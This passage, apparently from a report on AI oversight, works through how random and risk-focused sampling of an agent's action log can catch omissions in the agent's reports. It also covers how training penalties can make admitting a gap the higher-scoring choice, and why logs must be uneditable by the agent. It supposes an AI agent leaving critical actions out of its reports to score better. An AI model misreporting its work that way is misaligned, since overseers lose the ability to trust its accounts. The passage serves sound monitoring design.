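A supervisor can also read part of the source directly. Suppose a log has 2,000 units (say, one action and its result each) and the supervisor reads 300 at random. If the report omits one critical unit, the supervisor has a 15% chance of reading it. If they would recognise its importance only half the time when they read it, their chance of finding the omission falls to 7.5%.

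Random checks are much more likely to catch problems that recur. If ten critical units are missing from the report, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 1 − 0.85^10, or 80%. If 19 are missing, it is just over 95%. Provided that the checker recognises each missing unit, a clean sample is good evidence that fewer than 19 critical units are missing, but it can't show that none are.

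The checker can improve the odds by reading the riskiest units first. Only 0.3% of the actions in the coding sessions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders. In a log of 2,000 actions that would be about six, so the checker could read all of them and choose the rest of its sample at random. Random sampling is still useful because nobody can list every kind of risky action in advance.

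Checks during training can make admitting a gap the higher-scoring choice, even if they find few omissions. In the example of the unread files, the grader notices 10% of omissions by itself. Adding an independent 15% chance of a check that always finds the gap raises the detection rate to 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 23.5%. Omitting the gap then loses 2.35 points on average, still less than the 3 points lost by admitting it. Raising the penalty for a detected omission from 10 points to 13 would increase the average loss to 3.06 points, so admitting the gap would score slightly better.

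All of this assumes the log is accurate. The software around the agent should record it somewhere the agent can't edit, and the checker should choose the sample after the agent has finished.
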